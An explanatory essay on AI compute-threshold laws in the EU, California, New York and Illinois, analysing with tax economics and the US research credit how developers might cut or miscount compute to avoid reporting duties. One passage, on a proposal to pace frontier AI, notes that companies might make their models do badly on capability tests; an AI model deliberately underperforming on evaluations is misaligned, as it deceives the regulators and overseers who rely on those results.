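# Whether AI oversight and compute-reporting requirements alter the behaviour they monitor

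## The reporting rules and what they measure

A small but growing set of laws is meant to let governments see what companies developing the largest AI models are building. Depending on the law, a developer must notify an authority, test its model for dangerous abilities, publish what it finds, report accidents or submit to an audit. No government wants to place these duties on every university group that trains a model, so each law uses a measurable quantity, called its base, to decide who owes them. In current laws, the base is the amount of computation that went into a model, sometimes together with the company's revenue.

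Developers also know which quantity the law measures, and to some extent they control it. A company slightly above a legal threshold might train a smaller model, count its computation differently, or change nothing. Economists have long studied the same problem in taxation, where taxing a quantity gives people a reason to change it. Whether this matters for AI depends first on what the laws measure and what consequences they attach to the result.

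### Training compute

The models at issue are very large collections of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust little by little as they work through text or other data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute measures how much work was done, not how fast it was done. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article first published in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens it to the distance a car has travelled.

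Developers can estimate the total from the model's design by multiplying the number of operations per token (a word or piece of a word) by the number of training tokens. For an ordinary language model, the rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters therefore needs about 6 × 400 billion, or 2.4 × 10^12, operations per token. Training it on 50 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

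The other method estimates compute from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Ten thousand such chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so this method also requires knowing what share of the rated speed they achieved.

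Both works note that there is no agreed standard for the measurement. Heim and Koessler don't think this matters much, because the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, which makes small differences between methods negligible by comparison. They are probably right when the aim is to sort the whole field into large and small models, but a 20% difference between two methods can determine whether any duty applies to a developer close to a threshold.

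### Why legislators chose it

Legislators care about risk, but nobody can measure the risk of a model that doesn't exist yet. Large training runs cost so much that developers plan them in detail, so they can estimate the total compute before training starts. A law based on that estimate can require precautions during training, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft, while a test of the finished model's capabilities would come too late to trigger them.

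Outsiders can also check the figure. Companies that rent out computing power know how much each customer has used, and Heim and Koessler point out that they can confirm it without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. Compute is also correlated with capability. Researchers have found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the compute used to train a model and the size of its prediction errors, and models with smaller errors tend to be able to do more. Larger training runs also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, which leaves most academic groups and small firms well below both thresholds.

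California's legislature wrote similar preferences into its statute. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether a developer could tell before training that it would be covered, how simple coverage is to determine, and whether other parties could verify it.

The weakness of compute as a measure is its loose link to risk. Compute predicts error, error predicts capability and capability predicts risk, but each prediction is imprecise, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms for language models have been worth a doubling of the compute budget every nine months. As algorithms improve, developers can train equally capable models with less compute, so more of the models a fixed threshold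 was meant to cover fall below it. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve only as a first filter. Models above the threshold would be subject to notification and testing, and the test results should mostly determine which expensive safeguards the developer needs. The US Environmental Protection Agency already takes this approach in its ecological risk assessments, first checking whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration and only then studying the site in depth.

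Heim and Koessler also claim that compute is hard to circumvent, because with a given design and training method, a developer that cuts compute gets a less capable model, and so presumably a less risky one. This seems correct, but a developer that expects the last fifth of a training run to add little may still accept a less capable model to stay below a reporting threshold. Heim and Koessler class improvements in algorithms as natural progress rather than avoidance, although a compute threshold gives developers one more reason to look for such improvements.

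### The laws

The United States set the first compute threshold, 10^26 training operations, in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. Companies that were training or planning models above the threshold had to tell the government, describe how they protected the parameters, and share the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm). A separate clause covered the owners of very large computing clusters. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under the order that would have made these reports quarterly. The rule never took effect, and President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

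The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets a lower threshold than the American rule, at 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that general-purpose models above this threshold pose "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm, and imposes duties on that basis. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it takes about twenty months to rise from the European threshold to the American one.

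In the United States, the states have taken over setting the reporting rules. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 while objecting that it was not specific enough, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that align it with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The original version had a second test, compute costs above $100 million (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*), which the amended text omits. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety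 Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies its yearly independent audit as the requirement that goes beyond the other two states' laws.

| Law | Training compute above | Duties of every covered developer | Further duties above $500 million revenue | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | None | August 2025 for general-purpose models |
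| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments; send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California, but 72 hours for incidents | As in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | 1 January 2027 |
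| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As in New York | As in New York, but a disclosure statement every year, plus a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |

The three state laws share most of their wording. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted law in a public archive of AI legislation, shows two tiers of duties that could affect how a developer responds. The lower tier is very light. If a developer crosses 10^26 but has modest revenue, its transparency report need contain little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. All the duties concerning catastrophic risk are in the higher tier, and a developer with large revenue takes on the whole list at once. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50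 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

Revenue here means the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year, so it is fixed before a company decides what to train this year. Compute is not fixed in the same way, but California's rule partly takes a developer's plans into account. A company that has begun training is covered if it "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. New York kept that phrase, according to the amended text published by the New York State Senate, and Illinois left it out. All three states also count fine-tuning and other later training, although Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the main run.

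The penalties are small next to the sums at stake. In New York, a large developer risks up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same limits. A $1 million fine is about 1.4% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler give for a training run at the threshold. Violations can add up, and a public finding of non-compliance could cost a company more than the fine. Still, these amounts suggest that a developer would be foolish to sacrifice much of a model's value just to avoid being covered by the statute.

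The Illinois audit may matter more than the fines. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted versions of the documents it publishes, and must post a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit requirement begins a year after the disclosure statement, so no developer has yet undergone an audit required by the Illinois law.

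Federal law could still displace all this. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two House members introduced in July 2026, also covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Its original version would have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand. The administration has also tried to override state laws through measures such as an executive order of December 2025, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. In early December 2026, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still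 described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

### Four ways to respond

Suppose a company with revenue above $500 million plans the training run worked out earlier, which uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. The company faces a rule like California's, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

The reporting requirement may improve a developer's behaviour as the legislature intended. Knowing that it must publish a summary of its risk assessment, the developer may test its model more thoroughly than it otherwise would have, discover that the model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack, and fix this before release.

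The company may instead stop training at 41 trillion tokens. The total is then 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model falls outside the definition and the duties never arise. The company's figure is accurate, but the model is a little worse than the one the company wanted to build. The rule has changed how the company develops its model, but the change serves only to avoid the duties.

A third company in the same position might train on all 50 trillion tokens but calculate its compute from the running hours of its chips instead of from tokens. If it assumes that the chips achieved 32% of their rated speed when 40% would be right, the same run comes out at 9.6 × 10^25. This is a reporting response, in which the activity stays the same and only the way of counting or describing it changes. Such responses range from an honest choice between two defensible methods to plain falsehood, and without a standard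 method it can be hard to say where a given figure falls.

Finally, the company may not respond at all, and may train the model and publish the documents it had already planned. This is a serious possibility. The California legislature wrote in the statute that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and its only complaint was that some did not report consistently and sufficiently. The statute also lets a developer meet the transparency requirement with a system card, a technical document that many companies were already issuing with their models. For a developer like that, the law adds some cost and the risk of a penalty, but may not change its decisions.

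These cases affect the public and the regulator differently. When a reporting rule leads to more testing that catches a real danger, the public benefits because the rule changed behaviour. A shortened training run is a waste unless the missing capability would have done more harm than good. An altered compute count wastes almost nothing but misleads the regulator about the model's size. If nothing changes, the regulator gets accurate information, and the public gets the value of that information minus the cost of producing it.

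These cases are hard to tell apart from outside, and the design of the state laws makes it harder. Developers above the threshold publish documents that others can read and compare with earlier ones, but those below it file nothing under these laws. The company that stopped at 41 trillion tokens and the one that miscounted would both be missing from the record, along with every company that never meant to train a model that large.

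## When a duty changes a developer's choices and when it does not

A duty changes a decision only if the cost of the duty depends on that decision. Suppose a safety report costs $2 million to prepare, whether the developer spends $100 million or $400 million on compute. The developer can't lower that cost by training a smaller model, so the report gives it no reason to train one. If the report instead cost 2% of the developer's spending on compute, each dollar of compute would cost the developer $1.02, and the least valuable part of the training run might no longer be worth paying for.

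Economists call a cost lump-sum if it stays the same whatever the developer does, and proportional if it rises in step with a base, such as spending on compute. A base is responsive if the developer's present choices can change it, and fixed if they can't. Spending on compute is responsive, so Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect a compute tax to distort investment as long as people remain the economy's main consumers. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* adds that a tax that sharply reduces AI use also shrinks its own base, so a government can't count on it both to slow AI down and to raise much money.

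Whether a duty distorts behaviour depends on the decision in question, because the same duty can be a lump-sum cost for one decision and not for another. The cost of California's transparency reports rises with the number of models a company releases but hardly at all with their size. A company might therefore release fewer models but still train each of them as planned. The cost of the regular summaries of internal risk depends on neither the number of models nor their size.

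For a developer well above the legal thresholds, most of the duties in the AI laws probably cost about the same whatever the size of the model. Writing a safety framework or hiring an auditor shouldn't cost much more for a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations than for one trained with 2 × 10^26. A developer that expects to land near a threshold faces a different choice, because training a slightly larger model could incur the whole cost at once.

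### The value lost when a choice changes

A simple model shows how large the effect might be. A developer spends C on compute and gains V = 40√C − C, both in millions of dollars. The term 40√C is the value of what the compute produces. The square root gives diminishing returns, since the developer must buy four times the compute to get twice the value. One more dollar of compute produces 20/√C dollars of value, so the developer keeps buying until this falls to one dollar, at C = 400. Its gain is then 800 − 400 = 400.

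A duty that costs 10% of the developer's compute spending makes each dollar of compute effectively cost $1.10, so the developer stops buying when 20/√C equals 1.10, at about C = 331. Complying costs it about 33. Before subtracting that cost, the smaller training run yields a gain of 396.7 instead of 400. The missing 3.3 is the excess burden, which is value that no one receives because the developer changed its plans. This loss is in addition to the 33.

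At a rate of 1% the developer cuts its compute only to 392, and the excess burden is 0.04, or about $40,000 on a budget of $400 million. A tenfold cut in the rate has reduced the waste more than eightyfold. The reason lies in the standard approximation:

excess burden ≈ ½ × t² × e × B

Here t is the rate, the cost of the duty per dollar of the base. B is the size of the base before the duty applies, 400 in the example. The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which the base falls when its price rises by one percent.

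The formula follows from how the developer decides how much to spend on compute. Without a duty, the last dollar it spends only just pays for itself, so giving up that dollar loses almost nothing. Each further dollar it cuts would have earned more above its cost, and it stops cutting when the next dollar would have earned t above its cost, because the saving on the duty no longer justifies the loss. The loss per dollar therefore runs from zero to t and averages about ½t. The amount of compute it gives up is the percentage fall, e × t, multiplied by B. Multiplying the average loss by this amount gives the formula, ½t × etB. The rate enters twice because a higher rate makes the developer give up more compute and also more valuable compute.

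In the example the elasticity is 2, so the formula gives ½ × 0.01 × 2 × 400 = 4 for a 10% duty. This is a little above the exact 3.3, because the formula predicts a cut of 80 and the developer cuts only 69. For a 1% duty, the two figures agree. Korinek and Lockwood rely on the same rule when they note that the cost of distortions tends to rise with the square of the tax rate.

Because the excess burden grows with the square of the total charge, a duty adds more waste when other governments already regulate the same developer. A duty equivalent to 1% of a developer's compute adds 0.04 to the excess burden if it is the only charge. If the developer already bears other charges worth 10% of its compute, the same duty raises the total to 11% and adds 0.62, about sixteen times as much. Whether a small proportional duty is harmless therefore depends on the other charges on the same compute. This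 gives regulators in different places a reason to accept one another's paperwork, beyond the hours it would save.

The excess burden depends on the elasticity, e, as well as the rate. If the base can't respond, e and the excess burden are both zero however high the rate, which is why a fixed base is attractive. The elasticity of 2 in the example comes from the square root in the developer's value function, not from any measurement of AI companies. The formula also counts only value to the developer. If the compute the developer gave up would have harmed other people, the calculation would have to include what they might gain from the cut.

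### Small developers and flat duties

Suppose the government replaces the 10% duty with a flat one that costs every developer $33 million. The large developer again buys compute until the last dollar spent brings in just one dollar, because the duty costs the same however much compute it buys. It spends $400 million on compute and has $367 million left after complying. Under the proportional duty, it spent about the same on compliance but had only $363.6 million left.

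A smaller developer, with V = 8√C − C, would spend 16 on compute and gain 16. A compliance cost of 33 exceeds that gain, so the developer shuts down or never starts. Under the 10% duty, it would have cut its compute spending to about 13, paid 1.3 to comply and kept operating.

| $ million | No duty | Duty of 10% of compute | Flat duty of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer: compute | 400 | 331 | 400 |
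| Large developer: gain after duty | 400 | 363.6 | 367 |
| Small developer: compute | 16 | 13.2 | 0 |
| Small developer: gain after duty | 16 | 14.5 | 0 |

The flat duty does change the choice of whether to develop AI. With one developer of each size, it eliminates the 16 that the small developer would have gained, while the proportional duty's excess burden is about 3.4 for the two together. With this kind of value function, the flat duty drives out every developer that would have spent less than $33 million on compute. A charge is truly lump-sum only if nobody can escape it by any action. A charge on companies can't meet that standard, because a company can close, move, or decide not to enter the business. A decision not to enter is the hardest for a regulator to notice, because a company that was never founded leaves no record.

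Governments can protect small developers by exempting them, as the state laws do with their revenue test, but a company that outgrows the exemption faces a sudden jump in costs.

A government could instead charge developers a share of their net gain, V. If the charge is 10% of V, the large developer still chooses 400 and pays 40, and the small one still chooses 16 and pays 1.6. Neither developer trains less or leaves, because the choice that maximises V also maximises 90% of V. Economists use the word "rent" for any return above what is needed to bring about an activity, and in principle a government can tax rents without changing what anyone does.

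In practice, rents are hard to measure. Korinek and Lockwood describe a cash-flow tax that would isolate them by letting companies deduct all investment immediately, with no deduction for interest. But the government would have to treat losses in the same way as gains, which is difficult, and high profits may only be the reward for a risk that could have ended in bankruptcy. AI developers make very large and uncertain investments, so their high profits are especially likely to be mistaken for rents. The revenue figure in the state laws doesn't solve this problem, because it is gross revenue, before any costs. A government can also scale a fee to profits, but it can hardly scale the work of writing a safety framework that way. Most AI duties consist of such work, so for them the choice is between a roughly flat cost, with some developers exempt, and a cost that grows with what the developer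 builds.

### What "fixed" can mean

The word "fixed" can apply to the duty, the base or the threshold, and it carries a different implication in each case.

A flat duty costs each firm the same and, as the example showed, does not change how much compute developers use if they stay in business. A settled base can vary from firm to firm, but past events have already determined it, as with last year's spending on compute or the number of chips in a company's data centres on a past date. A developer deciding today how long to train its next model can't change either figure, so even a heavy duty on them need not affect the decision. The revenue figure in the state laws is also settled.

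An unchanging threshold gives no such assurance. The 10^26 threshold may stay in the statute for ten years, but each developer still chooses its own training compute and can therefore choose whether to cross it. The hypothetical company that stopped training at 41 trillion tokens was responding to a threshold that had not changed. Keeping the threshold constant probably makes avoidance easier, since a company can plan its next run knowing that the same number will apply when the run ends.

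Land is the classic fixed tax base. An owner can build on a plot or leave it empty but can't create or destroy land, so a tax on its unimproved value doesn't change how much land there is. Korinek and Lockwood extend the idea to radio spectrum, orbital slots and perhaps unique datasets, but they warn against confusing these with capital that "merely appears fixed in the short run". Rare-earth deposits, another of their examples, are less clearly fixed because investment may lead to the discovery of more.

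A company's stock of chips is fixed on the day an inspector counts them, but over the following two years the company can order more or fewer, rent capacity from someone else, or put its next data centre in another country. Korinek and Lockwood classify compute as reproducible capital for this reason. The elasticity in the formula is close to zero over a week but may be large over several years, and the long-run elasticity applies to a duty that lasts for years.

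### What developers expect next year

A duty based on past activity leaves developers' choices unchanged only as long as they don't expect the government to measure their activity again. If a government announces, without warning, a duty costing 10% of what each developer spent on compute last year, developers can't change that spending, so they go ahead with this year's training as planned.

If the government charges this duty every year, the large developer from the example knows that each dollar it spends on compute this year will add ten cents to next year's costs. If it discounts the future at 8% a year, those ten cents are worth about 9.3 cents today, so it behaves as though compute carried a 9.3% charge. It spends about 335 instead of 400, with an excess burden of 2.9. A duty on current compute would have cut its spending to 331, with an excess burden of 3.3, so using last year's figure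 delays the duty by a year but changes very little else.

Economists have long discussed this as the problem of the capital levy, a one-off tax on wealth that people already own. Once factories exist, taxing them looks ideal because the owners can't undo the decision to build them. Before they exist, the best policy is to promise not to tax them, so that people will build. A government that wins investors' trust with such a promise therefore has a reason to break it later, and investors can foresee this. Korinek and Lockwood cite these "time-consistency concerns", and the objection that such a levy is a form of expropriation, as reasons why much of the literature doesn't treat it as a practical instrument. They also note that a tax can act as a capital levy without being called one. For example, an unexpected rise in a consumption tax is an implicit levy on existing savings.

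A promise not to repeat a duty is weaker if developers even partly doubt it. Suppose the government says that the duty on last year's compute will never return, but the developer thinks there is an even chance that it will. The expected charge is then about 4.6%, the developer cuts its compute to 365, and the excess burden is 0.8. This is a little more than a quarter of the excess burden when the developer is sure the duty will be charged every year, because halving the rate roughly quarters the burden. A promise that companies only half believe would still be worth making, but AI companies have reason to doubt any commitment in this field because the first American reporting requirement lasted less than fifteen months.

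The same difficulty arises when a government uses past performance to set a target. In a planned economy, a factory that exceeded its quota could expect a higher one the following year, so its managers had a reason to hold back. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called the use of current performance in setting future targets "an almost universal feature of economic planning". He modelled an enterprise that weighs the reward for producing more now against harder targets later. Each year's target is fixed by the time the year begins, and managers hold back only because they know how the planners will set the next one.

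Whether people hold back can depend on how much competition there is for their work. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments in which employers could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. The ratchet effect was substantial without competition in the labour market and nearly disappeared with it, plausibly because an employer who exploits a productive worker will lose that worker to someone else. A developer that wants to sell in a country can't choose a different regulator there, so its position is closer to that of the workers in the market without competition.

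Outside the laboratory the evidence is weaker. *The Ratchet Effect*, published in 2024, used nine annual surveys of managers and executives from 2011 to 2019, and showed that the tests in earlier research could detect a ratchet where none existed. Managers who did well found their next target easier on average, not harder as a ratchet would imply, especially where long-term commitments were more credible. It seems that many firms have learned not to punish good results. But a firm has a reputation to protect because it deals with the same managers year after year, and a legislature that changes hands every few years may find it harder to build one.

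A ratchet has already appeared in proposals for regulating AI. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government set rules on how developers divide their compute and adjust those rules to the measured capability of their models. It concedes that companies might make their models do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably catch this, but companies would still have the same incentive as the factory managers.

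### The American research credit

The United States has tried both a moving base and a fixed base for its research tax credit for companies. Unlike a duty, the credit benefits companies, so they want a low base, but the logic is otherwise the same.

Congress introduced the R&D tax credit in 1981 to encourage research that companies would not otherwise have done. To avoid paying for research they would have done anyway, it gave each company its own base and paid 25% of any research spending above it. The base was the company's average spending on qualifying research over the previous three years, or half of its current spending if that was higher (Rao 2016, *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending?*).

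The payment equals 25% of current research spending minus 25% of the base. If the base were fixed, subtracting the second part would save the government money without weakening the incentive, because each extra dollar of research would still earn 25 cents. But under the 1981 formula, an extra dollar of research raised the base by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years, which reduced the company's credit by 8.3 cents each year. Those losses add up to the 25 cents the company first gained, so it had in effect received an interest-free loan. For a company with a 10% annual discount rate, the losses were worth 20.7 cents at the start, so the 25% credit rewarded an extra dollar of research with 4.3 cents.

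The tax credit gave some companies a reason to postpone research. If a company's research was below its base this year, an extra dollar earned no credit but still raised its base for the next three years. If the company expected to be above its base in all three years, each extra dollar would lose it future credits worth about 21 cents in present value.

The estimates agree well with this arithmetic. Hall (1993), in *R&D Tax Policy During the 1980s*, calculated that the effective rate for manufacturing companies was around 4% for most of the decade, compared with a statutory rate of 20 to 25%, and attributed the gap mainly to the rolling base. She also summarises an earlier study by Altshuler, which put the average at only 1.3% in 1981. Rao used confidential tax returns. Among the companies she could match to published accounts, 45.6% faced a negative rate in 1981, and the credit raised the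 average cost of additional research by 3.8%. Published accounts alone would have put the share with a negative rate at only 11.8%, so an outsider could not have seen how badly the incentive was working. Rao points out that 1981 was unusual because it was the credit's first year, and many companies may not have had time to increase their research enough to qualify. Over 1981 to 1991 as a whole, only about 3% of her main sample faced a higher cost than they would have without the credit.

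Companies responded to the small incentive that remained, although researchers took some time to establish this. GAO's *Tax Policy and Administration*, a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, estimated that the credit generated between $1 billion and $2.5 billion of extra research from 1981 to 1985 and cost $7 billion in revenue. Hall explains that the agency calculated the extra research from an effective rate of 3 to 5% and an assumed elasticity of between 0.2 and 0.5. She instead estimated the elasticity from company accounts and found it to be about 1 in the short run. Rao used the changes in the law between 1986 and 1990, and calculated how each one would have altered a company's incentive if its research had stayed at the level of two years earlier. Otherwise, she could have mistaken a high rate that resulted from higher spending for the cause of that spending. She found that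 a 10% fall in the after-tax cost of research raised the ratio of research to sales by 19.8%, an elasticity of about 2. Hall and Rao both concluded that the credit brought in more research than it cost in revenue.

Rao's estimate happens to match the elasticity of the developer in the example, and using Hall's instead would halve the excess burden. Neither estimate concerns compute, but they suggest that companies' research spending can be quite sensitive to its price, and that a proportional duty on it would therefore do some harm at high rates.

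Part of the response may have come from companies relabelling existing research. In a smaller sample, Rao found that companies reacted largely by increasing the kind of research that qualified for the credit. Another version of *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending?* cites a 1984 study by Eisner, Albert and Sullivan, in which qualifying research grew almost 26 percentage points faster than other research between 1980 and 1981. A company can produce this pattern by moving its scientists to different projects or by describing the same projects differently. The tax authority questioned the credit claimed by 79% of the corporations it audited, according to GAO, and many of its agents thought the definition of qualifying research was unclear.

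GAO advised Congress to replace the moving average with a fixed base that would grow with the national economy. In 1989, Congress instead gave each established company a "fixed-base percentage", its qualifying research divided by its gross receipts over 1984 to 1988. New companies received 3%. The base became this percentage multiplied by the company's average receipts over the previous four years, but still could not be less than half of current research. For most companies that earned the credit, an extra dollar of research no longer affected later bases.

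Congress had fixed the percentage, but the base still rose with sales. For a company with a percentage of 3%, an extra dollar of receipts raises its four-year average by 25 cents, and so its base by three-quarters of a cent, in each of the next four years. At a credit rate of 20%, the company loses 0.6 cents in total. This is technically a tax on sales, but no company would turn away a customer to avoid it. A base that responds to a company's choices can therefore do little harm if lowering it means giving up something far more valuable than the credit.

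The change seems to have strengthened the incentive for some companies and removed it for others. Hall found that the effective rate rose above 5% only in the last two years of her data, after the new base took effect. *Structural Change in the Research and Experimentation Tax Credit* (Gupta, Schmidt and Hwang, 2011) found that the median ratio of research to sales was about 15.9% higher in high-tech industries, and 9.4% higher in others, in the years after the change than in 1986 to 1989. But fewer companies were eligible overall. Rao also found that fewer companies earned the credit from 1990, and her tax data show a small rise in the average cost of research, which is not what one would expect from Hall's measure.

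These results don't isolate the effect of the base. In the same years, Congress also required companies to subtract the credit from their deductible research expenses, which reduced the value of a 20% credit to about 13 cents per dollar. That change would have raised the cost of research even if the new base worked perfectly. The arithmetic of the three later losses is therefore stronger evidence against the moving base than any comparison of research spending before and after 1989.

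Twenty years later, the fixed percentages were out of date. GAO's *Tax Policy* (2009) estimated that the credit had reduced the after-tax price of additional research by 6.4 to 7.3% in 2005, well above what Hall found for the 1980s. But the incentive was very uneven. Some companies received nothing, while others received up to 13% of their additional spending, and a substantial part of the credit went to research that would have happened anyway. GAO attributed much of this to the regular credit's base, which relied on a company's research in the mid-1980s, by then a poor guide to what it would have done in 2005 without a credit. The old percentages set the base too high for some companies ever to reach and so low for others that they could hardly fail to exceed it.

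Congress has since brought back a weaker form of the moving base. Companies may choose an alternative simplified credit, which the Congressional Research Service (2016) describes as 14% of research spending above half the company's average over the past three years. Because the base is only half the average, past spending reduces the credit by half as much as it would if the base were the full average.

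| Design | Credit rate | Base | Effect of an extra dollar of research on later bases | Reward for that dollar, at a 10% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 25% | Average research of the past three years | Adds 33 cents in each of three years | 4.3 cents |
| 1989 | 20% | Fixed percentage × average receipts of the past four years | None | 20 cents |
| Alternative simplified credit | 14% | Half the average research of the past three years | Adds 17 cents in each of three years | 8.2 cents |

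The rewards in the table apply to a company that stays above its base, has enough taxable profit to use the credit and, under the first two designs, spends no more than twice its base. They exclude the rule on deductions, which cuts the 1989 figure by roughly a third at the tax rates of the time. The simplified credit has a lower headline rate than the 1981 version, but its reward is almost twice as large.

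GAO's original suggestion of a base that grows with the national economy would have kept the base up to date without penalising research, because no company's research budget noticeably affects the size of the economy. The agency also wanted periodic reviews of the base, which could have restored the penalty if companies expected reviewers to look at their recent spending. AI regulators would find it harder to choose a suitable index. If they used the average compute of leading developers, each developer would still set part of its own base. With five companies of similar size doing most of the training, each extra dollar that one of them spends would raise the average by 20 cents.

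## When changing the choice is an improvement

So far, every cut in compute has counted as a loss, because the examples included only the developer. Economists call a tax distortionary if it changes what people choose, but the change is a loss only if the original choice was good for everyone it affected. A factory that can dump waste in a river for free will dump too much. A tax that makes it dump less is distortionary, but it benefits the people downstream.

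The usual remedy is a corrective charge, or Pigouvian tax. Whoever does the harmful activity pays an amount equal to the harm that one more unit of it does to others. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists several ways AI development might do such harm: environmental pressure on local communities, the displacement of workers and creative professions, and systemic risks from rapid development of the most advanced models.

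Suppose that each dollar the large developer spends on compute causes 10 cents of harm to other people. With no charge, it still buys 400 and gains 400 (all in millions of dollars), but it also causes 40 of harm, so the total value to everyone is 360. With a 10% charge, it buys about 331, as before. The developer gives up 3.3 of its gain, and the harm falls by 6.9, so total value rises to about 364. Some harm remains, as intended, because the developer gives up only the compute that isn't worth its price plus the harm.

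The developer also pays the state 33. This payment doesn't reduce the total, because the state can spend the money or cut another tax.

### Charges and compliance costs

A reporting duty takes up the time of engineers, lawyers and auditors who could have been doing other work, and it raises little or no money for the state. A developer that must spend 10 cents per dollar of compute makes the same decision whether the 10 cents goes to the treasury or to auditors. The difference is large for everyone else, because the treasury can spend the money on public services, while the auditors' time has been used up.

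| $ million | No duty | 10% charge paid to the state | 10% spent on compliance | Flat 33 spent on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 400 | 331 | 331 | 400 |
| Developer's gain before the duty | 400 | 396.7 | 396.7 | 400 |
| Harm to others | 40 | 33.1 | 33.1 | 40 |
| Work spent on compliance | 0 | 0 | 33.1 | 33 |
| Total value | 360 | 363.6 | 330.6 | 327 |

If the 10% goes on compliance work, total value falls to about 331, which is 29 less than with no duty. The duty is then worth having only if the information it produces is worth at least 29. If that information were used only to prevent harm from the same compute, it would have to prevent almost nine-tenths of the remaining harm, which is 33.

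A safety report with a flat cost of $2 million is much easier to justify, since it needs to prevent only a twentieth of the original $40 million in harm. The AI laws are probably closer to this case. The reports they require may also prevent harm elsewhere, for example when one developer's account of an accident warns another.

When compute is harmful, the flat duty of 33 does slightly worse than the proportional one, because it reduces neither the compute nor the harm. But this difference is small compared with the 33 that goes to paperwork under each duty. A government that wants less compute should charge for it, because making the paperwork expensive is a very wasteful way to get the same cut. New York's requirement that large developers pay a share of the regulator's costs falls between a charge and a paperwork burden, because the state receives the money but spends it on regulatory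 work.

### Taxing compute or taxing tokens

Most proposals for a compute tax have other aims, such as raising revenue or protecting jobs. The economist Simon Johnson, for example, has called such a tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". Korinek and Lockwood consider compute taxes mainly as a source of revenue, and in a footnote they set aside the use of these taxes to correct harms, including existential risks.

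For revenue, it matters most whether the tax falls on production or on final consumption. A tax on chips or computing capacity falls on production, but Korinek and Lockwood explain that a tax on tokens can work like a sales tax if businesses are exempt. Someone paying for a chatbot at home would owe the tax, but a drug company using the same model to search for new molecules would not.

The exemption follows from a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. A government that needs revenue should tax final consumption and leave companies' choice of inputs alone, because distorting that choice shrinks the output available to everyone. A tax per token would still reduce how much consumers use. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, similarly finds that client firms produce less and use fewer tokens when AI providers charge them per token, but not when they charge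 a flat subscription.

Korinek and Lockwood would favour taxing compute in a later economy where AI systems own most of the capital and spend much of the output on their own purposes. Consumption taxes would miss that spending. In their simplest model of such an economy, the best tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4%. Until such an economy arrives, they would exempt AI development from compute taxes. The exemption makes sense for raising revenue, but it would defeat a corrective charge aimed at dangerous training runs.

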